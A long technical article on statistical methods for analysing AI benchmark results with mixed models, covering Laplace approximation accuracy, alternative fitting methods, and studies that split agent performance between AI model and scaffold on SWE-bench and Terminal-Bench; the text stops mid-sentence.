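- The effective number of draws should be at least the number of draws kept per chain.
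- Plots of the chains should show them moving rapidly over the same range.

Sampling can fail even in established software. lme4 used to include a sampler called `mcmcsamp`, but Ghosh and colleagues report that lme4's developers removed it because they considered it unreliable, including for variances near zero.

Priors need as much care as convergence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, criticize HiBayES for relying on non-informative priors, but one prior in the Claude example is very informative. As printed, the equation gives coding and reasoning a common mean, and the prior for the standard deviation between them puts only a 0.3% probability on values above 0.3 logits. The observed pass rates are 1.78 logits apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9.

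This prior had little effect with thousands of responses. But with only 20 responses in each domain and the same pass rates, a rough calculation suggests that the prior would shrink the gap to less than a tenth of its observed size. HiBayES is meant for small evaluations, so its users should choose this prior to suit their own data rather than copy it from the example.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of results. A simple version is to refit the model with a wider and a narrower prior for each variance component. If the conclusion changes, the data alone aren't strong enough to support it.

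### How far Laplace scales

For two crossed sets of effects, the standard factorization in a Laplace fit can require work that grows as N^(3/2) or faster, where N is the number of observations. Laplace therefore scales no better than plain Gibbs sampling on a large matrix with similar numbers of AI models and items. It scales better if the number of AI models stays fixed, because the work then grows only in proportion to the number of items.

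Kündig and Sigrist tested these limits on 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 viewers of 84,000 films. Their method took just under four minutes, while lme4 took more than 38 hours. glmmTMB and three other implementations that use the standard factorization ran out of memory. Kündig and Sigrist treated the ratings as continuous with normal errors, for which the Laplace formula is exact, so they tested the matrix calculations but not the approximation.

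The iterative method in the GPBoost package for R and Python avoids factoring the matrix H. It solves the equations by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, which uses only H's nonzero entries, and estimates the determinant from 50 random vectors. In a simulation with a million pass/fail responses and 100,000 random effects, this was about 30,000 times faster than factoring H, and the random error in the log-likelihood had a standard deviation of only about 0.4.

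Standard software can also fail on smaller data sets if they have several large sets of effects. On 50,000 yes/no outcomes with four sets of effects and 25,000 levels in total, GPBoost took 15 seconds. lme4 ran for 67 hours without converging properly, and glmmTMB returned missing values.

A large AI benchmark suite is usually easier to fit than the film ratings. Suppose 300 AI models each answer 30,000 items, giving nine million responses. Removing the items first leaves a block of only 300 by 300, and one factorization takes about 1.4 billion multiplications. At a billion multiplications per second, a thousand factorizations would take about 22 minutes. For the films, the remaining block can have 84,000 rows and columns, and one factorization then takes some 70,000 times as many multiplications and nearly 30 gigabytes of memory.

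Extra terms can make the factorizations much slower. If the 300 AI models answer every item in ten templates, and the equation includes template and its interaction with AI model, the block grows to 3,310 by 3,310. The same thousand factorizations would then take nearly two days. Even without the templates, plain Gibbs sampling would be a poor substitute. With 30,000 responses per AI model and an ability variance of 1, it could need 7,500 rounds for one independent draw.

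### Other approximations

Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) is a compromise between Laplace and sampling. It applies the Laplace approximation at many values of the variance components and averages the results, weighting each value by its posterior probability. The intervals then include uncertainty about the variances, without any random draws. But INLA still factors a large matrix. Kündig and Sigrist tested the R-INLA package on 33,000 yes/no decisions about employees' access to company resources. Even in a faster mode that uses only the best variance values, it took 26 minutes, compared with four minutes for glmmTMB and half a minute for GPBoost.

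Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form. The usual version treats groups of unknowns as independent, so it ignores the trade-off between the intercept and the average ability. For the matrix of 166 AI models and 500 items, with both variances at 1, it would give the intercept a standard error of about 0.007, when the correct value is 0.09. This problem affects differences between AI models much less if the matrix is complete, because a shift common to all abilities cancels out.

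Expectation propagation also uses normal curves, but it matches the mean and variance of each response's contribution, whereas Laplace matches the curvature at the peak. In *Fast and Accurate Binary Response Mixed Model Analysis via Expectation Propagation*, Hall, Johnstone and colleagues (2018) found it about as fast as Laplace and proved that its estimates approach the true values as the data grow. Their method is for nested effects, so it doesn't apply directly to a response matrix.

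Bellio and colleagues replace the large integral with three simpler fits, an approach called composite likelihood. They use a probit model, which has a cumulative normal curve in place of the logistic one. One fit ignores all random effects, one includes only the row effects and one only the column effects. Leaving out the columns makes the row variance too small in a known way, so a formula can correct it:

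row variance = τ_row(1 + τ_col) / (1 − τ_row × τ_col)

τ_row and τ_col are the variances from the two partial fits. If both are 0.5, the corrected variance is 1. In simulations, the computing time grew in proportion to N, while Laplace times grew as N^1.13 to N^1.30. Extrapolated to 100 million observations, that means 45 minutes instead of nearly 13 days. The theory requires that no row or column hold a substantial share of the data, which rules out a benchmark with only ten AI models.

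| Method | Speed | Uncertainty | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, standard factorization | Fast unless two or more sets of effects are large | Approximate; variances usually treated as known | Poor fit to lopsided distributions |
| Laplace in GPBoost | Minutes for millions of responses | As above | Same approximation, plus a small random error |
| Collapsed Gibbs | Fast per draw | Full posterior | Guarantee needs equal counts; often needs custom code |
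| Hamiltonian sampling | Slow for millions of responses | Full posterior | Many passes through the data |
| INLA | Slower than Laplace | Includes the variances | High memory use with large crossed effects |
| Variational inference | Fast | Often too narrow | Ignores correlations between groups of unknowns |
| Composite likelihood | Grows in proportion to the data | Standard errors for fixed effects | Two crossed effects and a probit curve only |

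### Which method to use

Laplace in lme4 or glmmTMB is a sensible default for comparing AI models on a benchmark with hundreds of items, because it is fast enough to try several equations and each model's ability is estimated from many responses. With up to roughly 100,000 responses, the evaluator can then fit the chosen equation once with a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler. If the priors are wide enough to have little influence, close agreement between the two fits is evidence that the Laplace approximation is adequate.

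Sampling should be the main method if there are only a few dozen responses per AI model, if successes are rare, or if the conclusion depends on a variance estimated from a handful of raters or templates. These fits are usually small enough to finish in minutes, so the choice of priors matters more than the computing time.

With millions of responses and several large sets of effects, GPBoost is the practical choice for a logistic model. Composite likelihood is an alternative if a probit model with two sets of effects is enough. Variational inference is useful for exploring the data, but its intervals shouldn't be reported unchecked. To check a large Laplace fit, the evaluator can run a sampler on a random subset of items, keeping every response to each one. Sampling responses instead would leave fewer attempts per item and make the approximation look worse than it is on the full data.

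## What fitted models showed on real benchmarks

Each run on a coding leaderboard combines an AI model with a scaffold, and either may contribute to a high pass rate. Bulut used a mixed model to estimate how much each contributes. The first data set holds 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, submitted between October 2023 and September 2026, with pass rates from 0.4% to 79.2%. Every run has a result on all 500 tasks, so raw pass rates rank the runs in the same order as Rasch abilities would. A mixed model can also help explain the differences between runs and predict results for combinations of AI model and scaffold that nobody has run.

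Bulut's equation splits ability into three random effects:

logit P(success) = intercept + AI model + scaffold + pair − difficulty

The pair effect is the part of a run's ability that the effects of its AI model and scaffold don't explain. Bulut fitted the equation with the Laplace approximation in lme4, and each fit took a few minutes. Adding the AI model and scaffold effects to a plain Rasch model lowered AIC by 112, so a run's AI model and scaffold help explain its ability.

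### How much comes from the scaffold

| Data | AI model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 runs with one disclosed AI model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core of 35 runs | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core of 98 runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

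The table gives each effect's share of the variance in ability, with 95% intervals where Bulut computed them. The 38% for scaffolds in the first row is hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 AI models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one AI model. Some of this is unavoidable, because the teams behind 34 runs didn't disclose their AI model, and Bulut counts each of these as a separate AI model that appears in only one run.

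When a run's AI model and scaffold both appear nowhere else, the fit can only divide the run's ability between the two in the estimated proportions. The mixed model also assumes that good AI models are no more likely than bad ones to run in good scaffolds. But a scaffold that teams used only in 2024 can't have run with the AI models of 2026, so some of the progress in AI models may show up as a difference between scaffolds.

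Bulut reduced the data to a connected core to get a better-supported split. The procedure removes every run whose AI model appears in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold ran with only one AI model. This can leave other AI models with a single scaffold, so the procedure repeats until no more runs drop out. The SWE-bench core has 10 AI models and 10 scaffolds, and the scaffold share falls to 14% in it.

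The intervals come from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data sets from the fitted mixed model, refits the model to each one and records how much the shares vary. The interval for the scaffold share in the core runs from 2% to 39%, so the core data don't rule out the 38% from the full data. The limits are rough because Bulut simulated only 100 data sets, and only two or three of the resulting shares lie beyond each limit.

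The shares also depend on which AI models are in the data. The standard deviation between scaffolds falls a little, from 1.09 logits in the full data to 0.92 in the core, while the standard deviation between AI models rises from 1.29 to 2.26. The scaffold share therefore falls mainly because the AI models in the core differ more in ability. If the variance between AI models had stayed at its full-data value, the scaffold share would still have been 30%. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 72%, which is a lot for someone choosing between two similar AI models.

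Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent does in a computer terminal. Its leaderboard tests every submission with the same program and calls for five attempts per task. Bulut used 62,682 attempts from 143 runs, which Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) had collected for *Agent Psychometrics*. AI models and scaffolds are crossed much more often here, with 29 of the 55 AI models running in more than one scaffold, so the intervals are narrower. Restricting the data to the core hardly changes the shares.

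Bulut entered the five attempts as counts, without an interaction between run and task, so the model treated repeated attempts at a task as independent, which could have exaggerated the pair effect. But scoring each task by the majority of its attempts avoids this problem and gave almost the same shares (89%, 8% and 3%).

### Evidence from other agent benchmarks

On both leaderboards, teams chose which AI model to run in which scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) avoids that weakness with an experiment in which three open-weight AI models each attempted 642 tasks in each of three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the AI model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Three scaffolds are a small sample, but the result agrees with Bulut's that the AI model matters more than the scaffold. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use than on outcomes, and one AI model used twice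 as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the AI model held fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve AI models with the scaffold held fixed. Twelve draws from a normal distribution tend to span a wider range than five. After adjusting for that, the variance between AI models is about six times the variance between scaffolds, the same ratio as in Bulut's SWE-bench core. Most of these scores come from single runs, so the agreement may be partly luck. The paper also cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a scaffold effect can include how carefully someone connected the scaffold to the benchmark.

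By contrast, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated almost equal standard deviations for scaffolds (0.79 logits) and AI models (0.78) when it fitted a Bayesian mixed model to 29,923 results from nine agent benchmarks. But the interval for scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so the data are consistent with either a negligible or a dominant scaffold effect. The study had only 13 scaffolds, and 11 of them appeared on only one benchmark. Many were built for a particular benchmark, and such scaffolds may well differ more from a general-purpose scaffold than coding scaffolds differ from one another.

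That study also estimated interactions that Bulut's equation leaves out. The scaffold-task interaction had a standard deviation of 1.03 logits, compared with 0.88 for the interaction between AI model and task. Changing the scaffold may therefore change which tasks a system solves, even if its average stays about the same. Bulut's variance shares don't show this because they describe only a run's overall ability.

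### Whether the two abilities simply add up

Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of an AI model part and a scaffold part, with no pair effect. They report that this works, but warn that it may not continue to as developers train AI models together with specialized scaffolds. Bulut tested the assumption by removing the pair effect and refitting. The test statistic, twice the resulting drop in log-likelihood, was 228 on all the SWE-bench runs, 185 in the SWE-bench core and 181 in the Terminal-Bench core. If the true variance of the pair effect were zero, the statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

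These results clearly reject strict additivity, but they don't prove that particular AI models suit particular scaffolds. Bulut's equation has one pair effect per run, so the effect also absorbs differences between runs with the same labels, such as a newer version of the scaffold or a larger budget of attempts. Those differences alone could make the test reject additivity. In the SWE-bench core, removing the scaffold effect instead gave a statistic of only 2.6. Once the fit includes pair effects, those 35 runs don't clearly show that some scaffolds are better than others on average.

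Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, looked for interactions more directly on the same leaderboard. They took pairs of scaffolds that had both run with the same two AI models and checked whether the gap between the scaffolds was the same with each AI model. The gap differed significantly in six of the nine comparisons. With GPT-4o, a scaffold from the company EPAM scored lower than the Agentless scaffold, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored higher.

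Their significance test resampled tasks but not submissions, so it overstates the certainty of such reversals. EPAM submitted three runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Figures from Liu and colleagues, combined with Bulut's, put the average of those runs only a dozen or so tasks ahead of Agentless. If only the lowest of the three runs had counted, Agentless would have led with both AI models.

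The choice of scaffold rarely changed which AI model did better. Bulut found 15 cases where two AI models had both run in the same two scaffolds. The models' order reversed in only two of them, both with small gaps. An additive equation is therefore a reasonable approximation for comparing AI models, but the pair effect has a standard deviation of 0.54 logits in the full data, which is too large to ignore when predicting a particular run.

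### Predicting runs from their labels

Bulut tested such predictions by leaving runs out of the fit and estimating their pass rates from the AI model and scaffold alone. Bulut left out a fifth of the runs at a time on SWE-bench and one run at a time on Terminal-Bench. The table compares the average errors, in percentage points, with those of three simple baselines. The additive rule adds the AI model's mean pass rate to the scaffold's and subtracts the overall mean.

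| Runs left out | Number | Mixed model | Mean of same AI model | Additive rule | Overall mean | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, AI model and scaffold seen only apart | 36 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 94% |
| SWE-bench, only one of them seen | 83 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 16.1 | 96% |
| SWE-bench, same pair seen | 24 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 58% |
| Terminal-Bench, AI model and scaffold both seen | 102 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 18.4 | 93% |

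On SWE-bench, the mixed model predicted the score of a new pairing no more accurately than the mean of the same AI model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench, it was more accurate by less than a point. Someone who only wants a predicted score therefore gains little from fitting the mixed model.

When only the AI model or only the scaffold had appeared in other runs, the additive rule beat the mixed model. In most of these cases the unseen part was probably the AI model, because the mean for the same AI model predicted scores hardly better than the overall mean. A scaffold's average also reflects how good its developers' usual AI models are. That helps to predict their next submission, but the mixed model attributes part of the average to those AI models and so uses less of it.

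The mixed model also gives an interval with each prediction. For new pairings, the 95% intervals contained the run's ability, as estimated from all its results, about 95% of the time. They are wide, though, with the pair effect alone adding about 1.06 logits in each direction. If the predicted success rate on a task is 50%, the interval runs from 26% to 74% or wider.

For pairs that had already run, the intervals contained the ability only 58% of the time, or in 14 of 24 cases. Bulut had reused the earlier run's small standard error, as if a second submission with the same labels would be the same system. The variation among EPAM's three submissions shows how wrong that can be. A better equation would have one effect for the pair and another for the run:

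```
(1 | ai_model:scaffold) + (1 | run)
```

Only 12 combinations on SWE-bench have more than one run, so the estimate of the second variance would be rough. Including that variance would still widen the intervals for repeated pairs.

The clearest gain over raw averages came in short tests. Bulut replayed each left-out run as an adaptive test that picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate, because its outcome is the hardest to predict. After 25 tasks, the estimated pass rate differed from the full result by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the raw pass rate on 25 random tasks. Scoring those random tasks with the mixed model reduced the error to 4.8 points, so about 2 points of the improvement came from adjusting for difficulty and the rest from choosing the tasks well. The method requires difficulty estimates from earlier runs.

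The estimated AI model effects also predicted ability in a scaffold left out of the fit. The makers of Terminal-Bench ran many AI models in a reference scaffold called Terminus 2. Bulut refitted the data without those runs, and for the 25 AI models with results in both Terminus 2 and the remaining data, the estimated effects correlated 0.95 with ability in Terminus 2.

None of these results show what would happen if a team moved its AI model to another scaffold, because the data are observational and teams choose and tune the AI model and scaffold together. A developer can use the AI model effects to draw up a shortlist, but has to test the candidates in the scaffold it will deploy.

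### NIST's study of 22 AI models

In NIST's report AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to ordinary question benchmarks. They evaluated 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, NIST compared three ways to estimate generalized accuracy. The estimates were similar, but the simple average with its textbook standard error gave the widest 95% intervals, averaging over repeated runs of each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. With narrower intervals, evaluators can distinguish AI models that would otherwise appear tied, or get the same precision with fewer questions.

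The mixed model gets its extra precision from its assumptions. Mixed models of this kind usually assume that question difficulties follow a normal distribution and that questions hard for one AI model tend to be hard for the others, so each estimate can use results from all 22 AI models. If a benchmark mixes trivial questions with impossible ones, or if different questions are hard for different AI models, the interval may be too narrow. NIST therefore limits its claim to mixed models that are "well specified".

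Keller and colleagues also used simulations, where the true generalized accuracy is known and an analyst can count how often the intervals contain it. The true value for GPQA-Diamond is unknown, so the narrower intervals there don't by themselves show that the analysis is better. Bulut's 58% coverage for repeated pairs shows that an interval can be narrow because the equation omits a source of variation.

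The mixed model also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 AI models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Questions labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students or suitable for experts all had about the same median estimated difficulty, and the undergraduate group had the widest spread. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

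Human judgements of difficulty match results better on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators estimated how long each task would take. Liu and colleagues found that 49% of the tasks that all of the top ten systems solved were estimated to take under 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the tasks that none of them solved. Evaluators should therefore check labels against results before using them to balance a benchmark. If every AI model has a result for every question, the share of models that pass each question is enough for this check.

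NIST's comparison of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard shows that similar average scores can hide different kinds of variation. "Penguins in a Table" asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. A set of the AI models averaged about 83% on both. They answered repeated questions more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from one table question to another.

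Suppose an AI model always passes 83 of the 100 questions in one set and always fails the other 17, but has an 83% chance of passing each question in a second set. Repeated runs would make the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise only on the second set. Taking the majority of five answers would still give 83% on the first set, but about 96% on the second if each question has a single correct answer and the attempts are independent. An evaluator with repeated runs could also tell the two sets apart without fitting a mixed model, by comparing the variance within questions with the variance between them.

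## How accurate the approximation is with crossed effects

Bulut's variance shares come from Laplace fits with crossed effects, and an evaluator can't check such fits in lme4 by adding quadrature points. The evaluator has to judge them from theory, simulations and a few data sets that statisticians have also analysed by slower methods. At ordinary pass rates, the accuracy depends mainly on the number of responses per random effect and much less on the total number of rows.

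### The cube-root condition

The best-known condition for the approximation to be accurate comes from Shun and McCullagh (1995), who studied integrals whose dimension grows with the data. They concluded that the Laplace approximation should be reliable if the number of random effects grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of observations. A matrix the size of NIST's GPQA-Diamond data, with 22 AI models and 198 items, has 220 random effects, one for each model and each item. If each model answers each item once, there are 4,356 responses, and the cube root of 4,356 is about 16.

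The condition is about growth rates, so a single data set can't strictly meet or fail it. But complete response matrices with one run per cell fail it however they grow. With I AI models and J items, there are IJ responses and I + J random effects. Since I + J is never less than 2√(IJ), the number of random effects grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses. Bellio and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation isn't asymptotically valid for crossed effects, so its estimates may not approach the true values however much data the evaluator collects. Repeating runs is a very slow way to meet the condition, because the cube root of the number of responses reaches 220 only at 10.6 million responses, or about 2,400 runs of every AI model on every item.

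### Responses per random effect

Applied literally, the condition would rule out nearly every mixed model of benchmark scores. Ogden (2018), in *On the error in Laplace approximations of high-dimensional integrals*, shows that it can be too strict or too lenient. Shun and McCullagh assumed, in effect, that information about every random effect grows with the total number of observations, but in a response matrix, a response to one item adds almost no information about the difficulty of another.

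Ogden's result counts the observations for each random effect separately:

error in the log-likelihood = at most of order Σ 1/nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of observations that involve random effect j, and the sum runs over all the random effects. With equal groups, the error vanishes as long as the number of groups grows more slowly than the square root of the number of observations, so the cube-root condition is stricter than necessary. But the condition is too weak when the groups are very unequal. Suppose 999 groups have about seven observations each and one more group has nearly a trillion. The cube root of the total is 10,000, well above the 1,000 random effects, but the sum is about 145. The observations in the largest group don't improve the approximation of the other 999 integrals.

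The table applies the sum to the matrix of 22 AI models and 198 items:

| Random effects | Number | Responses for each | Sum of 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities, one run per cell | 22 | 198 | 0.1 |
| Difficulties, one run per cell | 198 | 22 | 9 |
| Difficulties, five runs per cell | 198 | 110 | 1.8 |
| AI model × item interaction, five runs per cell | 4,356 | 5 | 871 |

Ogden works through grouped and nested examples but no crossed ones, so these sums are only a rough guide to where the error arises. They still show that almost all the error comes from the items. Five runs per cell reduce the items' part, but if the evaluator uses those same runs to estimate an interaction between AI model and item, the sum rises several hundredfold. A random effect for each response has the same problem when only two or three raters score it. Effects for raters or prompt templates usually don't, because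 each rater or template has many responses.

### Height and shape

The approximation error can move the peak of the likelihood surface only if it varies across parameter values, because a constant error changes the surface's height but not its shape.

Lele, Glen and Ponciano (2025), in *Practical Consequences of the Bias in the Laplace Approximation to Marginal Likelihood*, give an identity that separates the two kinds of error:

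Laplace likelihood / true likelihood = true density at the peak / normal density at the peak

Both densities on the right describe the random effects given the data, and the normal density is the one the Laplace approximation fits. A ratio of 0.9 at every trial variance doesn't change the estimate. If the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.8 as the trial variance rises, the approximation understates the support for high variances relative to low ones, and the variance estimate is too low.

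Ogden expects that Laplace estimates can be as good as exact ones even when the error in the log-likelihood does not vanish, because the estimates depend on the slope of the error. But Ogden warns in the earlier paper on sequential reduction that even the shape of the approximate log-likelihood can be wrong when the number of random effects is roughly proportional to the number of observations, as it is for an interaction with a few runs per cell.

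A simple calculation shows how large the error in shape can be. Suppose that equally able AI models pass half of all attempts, item difficulties have a variance of 1, and there are so many items that the exact likelihood peaks at the true variance. The Laplace likelihood peaks at a lower value:

| AI models per item | Estimated variance of difficulty (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
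| 22 | about 0.99 |

The estimate is too low because, for an item with both passes and failures, the integrand has heavier tails than the normal curve, so the Laplace approximation misses some of the area. It misses more when the trial variance is high, because the normal distribution of item effects then does less to keep the integrand close to normal.

The Laplace approximation can also overestimate a variance. In *Fitting Generalized Linear Mixed Models using Adaptive Quadrature*, Stringer and Bilodeau (2022) refitted the toenail infection trial with different numbers of quadrature points. The estimated variance between patients was 20.8 with the Laplace approximation and 16.0 with 25 points. Patients in that trial differed so much that many had the same outcome at every visit, and their integrands are lopsided like the one for the item with no successes in eight attempts. An evaluator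 therefore can't correct a Laplace variance by adding a fixed percentage.

### The salamander experiments

The standard test case for crossed effects is a set of three salamander mating experiments that McCullagh and Nelder published in 1989. Each experiment recorded 120 attempted matings as successes or failures. The animals came from two populations, roughbutt and whiteside. Each female met six males, and each male met six females. Females and males are therefore crossed much as AI models and items are, but each random effect has only six outcomes.

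Ruli, Sartori and Ventura (2015), in *Improved Laplace Approximation for Marginal Likelihoods*, compare estimates from several methods for the three experiments together, with a logistic mixed model:

| Method | Variance between females | Variance between males |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| Improved Laplace | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| Maximum likelihood by simulation | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Gibbs sampling | 1.50 | 1.36 |
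| Penalized quasi-likelihood | 1.35 | 0.93 |

The Laplace variances are about 17% below those from simulated maximum likelihood. The Gibbs estimates are higher still, but they are posterior means, and the posterior distribution of a variance usually has a long upper tail that pulls its mean above its peak. The gap between Gibbs and maximum likelihood therefore isn't evidence of an error in either.

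Christoffersen, Clements and colleagues (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Mixed Models with Probit Link Functions*, found the same pattern with a probit curve. Laplace estimated standard deviations of 0.626 for females and 0.576 for males, compared with 0.710 and 0.681 from a more exact Monte Carlo method. Estimates of the four fixed effects differed by less than 0.02 between the two methods. Laplace took 0.3 seconds, the Monte Carlo method 20 seconds and a Bayesian sampler nearly 13 minutes.

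The fixed effects stay accurate because the data largely determine the average success rates. A fit that underestimates the variance needs slightly smaller fixed effects to reproduce the same averages. In the logistic results, the effect for whiteside females with roughbutt males was −1.90 with Laplace and −1.95 with simulated maximum likelihood. Averaging over animals with the approximation from Zeger and colleagues gives success rates of 19.3% and 19.6%. The errors in the variance and the fixed effect nearly cancel in this average, and they should also nearly cancel in generalized accuracy, which is an average of the same kind.

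Laplace also gave a maximized log-likelihood of −210.1, compared with −206.9 for the Monte Carlo method. The difference of 3.2 changes AIC by 6.5 points. The error in the log-likelihood can differ between models with different random effects, so a gap of a few AIC points between Laplace fits is weak evidence for adding or dropping a term. Errors of this size are of little concern for Bulut's gap of 112 points.

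Six outcomes per random effect is few for a benchmark. In Bulut's SWE-bench data, each task has 166 responses and each run has 500, so the salamander results greatly overstate the bias to expect in that data. They are a better guide to an evaluation in which six AI models each attempted every item once.

### Many small groups

Most simulation studies of the Laplace approximation use separate groups instead of crossed effects, because quadrature then provides a nearly exact answer for comparison. Their results still apply to the items in a response matrix if the abilities are fixed effects, because each item is then a separate group whose size is the number of AI models that attempted it.

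Joe (2008) simulated yes/no outcomes in groups of two to nine. According to Stringer and Bilodeau, Joe found that five quadrature points gave estimates with essentially no bias in large samples, while three points gave intermediate results. Christoffersen and colleagues cite the study as one of those that found Laplace standard deviations too low.

Stringer also examined confidence intervals, using simulations with 100 to 1,000 groups of three to nine observations each. The Laplace approximation gave very large biases, and its 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. With enough quadrature points, the bias became small and coverage came close to 95%. Stringer made the test deliberately hard, with two strongly correlated random effects per group and a typical success rate of about 8%. Stringer expects the Laplace approximation to be adequate for larger groups but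 did not simulate them.

Adding more groups can make coverage worse. Each new group adds another integral with its own error, and if those errors have the same sign, the bias stays the same while the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In the example with five AI models per item, a rough calculation gives 95% intervals for the variance that cover the true value about 90% of the time with 198 items, but only about 60% with 1,980. *Inference for generalized additive mixed models via penalized marginal likelihood* (2025) reports the same kind of decline for intervals around a fitted curve as the number of groups rises. An evaluator with few AI models therefore can't correct this bias by adding items, although more responses to each item would help.

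Errors are smaller when the random effects vary less. Li and Signorelli (2026), in *A Comparison of R Packages for Estimating Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, ran 24 scenarios with 50 to 200 subjects and at most nine outcomes per subject. Half the scenarios had yes/no outcomes and half had counts. The true standard deviation between subjects was 0.8.

| Package and method | Average bias, fixed effects | Average bias, standard deviation | Typical error, standard deviation |
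|---|---|---|---|
| lme4, Laplace | 0.01–0.04 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| glmmTMB, Laplace | 0.01–0.07 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| GLMMadaptive, quadrature | 0.01–0.02 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The biases are absolute values averaged over the scenarios, and the typical error is the root mean squared error, which also includes random variation between data sets. Quadrature improved the typical error of the standard deviation more than its bias. Some of the Laplace packages' errors probably came from failed optimizations. lme4 and glmmTMB use the same approximation, but Li and Signorelli ran extra convergence checks only on lme4's fits and removed those that failed. Significance tests of the fixed effects had false-positive rates close to the intended 5% with both packages.

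### A failure without warnings

Lele and colleagues are more pessimistic about the approximation. They simulated 500 data sets from regressions in which the predictor is measured with error, so that its true value acts as a random effect. In a logistic regression, 95% intervals from the Laplace approximation covered the true slope 88% of the time, while intervals from a Monte Carlo likelihood covered it 99.5% of the time. In a Poisson regression for counts, coverage was 38% with Laplace and 84% with Monte Carlo. With a probit curve, the two methods barely differed. The usual convergence diagnostics showed no problem in any of their examples.

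In these models, unlike the ones used for benchmarks, each unknown predictor value has only one outcome and one noisy measurement, and the values come from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal. Lele and colleagues found that the approximation improved when they brought that distribution closer to normal. They trace the very low coverage for counts to integrands with more than one peak, which can't occur in a logistic mixed model with normal random effects and known variances.

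Their broader objection, that nobody can be sure whether a particular Laplace fit is right, is harder to dismiss. When they reduced the noise in the same four models, the Laplace and Monte Carlo likelihoods matched almost perfectly, so the accuracy depended on parameter values that an analyst doesn't know in advance. The objection is too strong for a response matrix, where the evaluator can count the responses per item and refit the equation by another method. But it is a good reason not to treat a clean convergence report as evidence of accuracy.

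### Consequences for an evaluation

Rankings are the safest result. In a complete matrix with fixed abilities and random difficulties, the approximation can't change the order at all. The likelihood depends on which AI model earned which total only through a factor

e^(ability of A × total of A + ability of B × total of B + …)

In a complete matrix, the Laplace version orders AI models by their totals, just as the exact one does. If the AI model with the higher total had the lower estimated ability, swapping the two abilities would raise the likelihood, since everything else in the formula would stay the same, so those estimates couldn't be at the peak. In an incomplete matrix the order can change, because a variance that is too low pulls the difficulties too close together, and the fit then adjusts too little for AI models that ran on an easier set.

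Estimates of fixed effects, such as the effect of reasoning or of an AI model's size, are usually reliable, though slightly too close to zero when the fit underestimates the variances. Estimates of variance components are the most prone to error, especially for items when few AI models were tested and for interactions when there are few runs per cell. These errors also affect estimated shares of variance. If the fit underestimates the item variance but gets the ability variance right, AI models seem to account for more of the total variance than they do.

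Intervals for generalized accuracy depend on the item variance only through its square root. With five AI models per item, a variance of 0.87 instead of 1 makes the items' part of the standard error about 7% too small. With three AI models, it is about 15% too small. Most evaluators could accept the 7% error, especially since the assumption that items are a random sample is often less accurate.

Stringer and Bilodeau offer a rule for deciding when to use more than one quadrature point. For M groups, the smallest of which has m observations, they recommend at least

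k = (3/2) × log M / log m − 2

points, rounded up. The rule keeps the error of the worst single integral below the statistical uncertainty that would remain with an exact likelihood. It allows the Laplace approximation (k = 1) when m is at least √M. Applied to items, this means that 198 items need at least 15 AI models and 1,000 items need 32. With 198 items and only five AI models, the rule calls for three points, and with three AI models it calls for six.

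The rule covers a single set of groups, so with crossed effects it is at best a rough screen. Bulut's data pass it easily, with 166 runs on each of 500 tasks, where 23 per task would be enough. To screen an interaction, its cells count as groups. An interaction with 4,356 cells would need 66 runs per cell to justify the Laplace approximation, and few evaluations can include that many.

### Repairs

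If the AI models and items are the only random effects, the simplest way to reduce the approximation error is to treat the AI models as fixed effects and integrate over the item effects with adaptive quadrature. If the equation has other random effects, the evaluator has to keep the crossed integral and use a more accurate approximation.

Ruli and colleagues' improved Laplace approximation starts from an identity: the integral equals the integrand at its peak divided by the probability density of the random effects there. It estimates that density in four steps:

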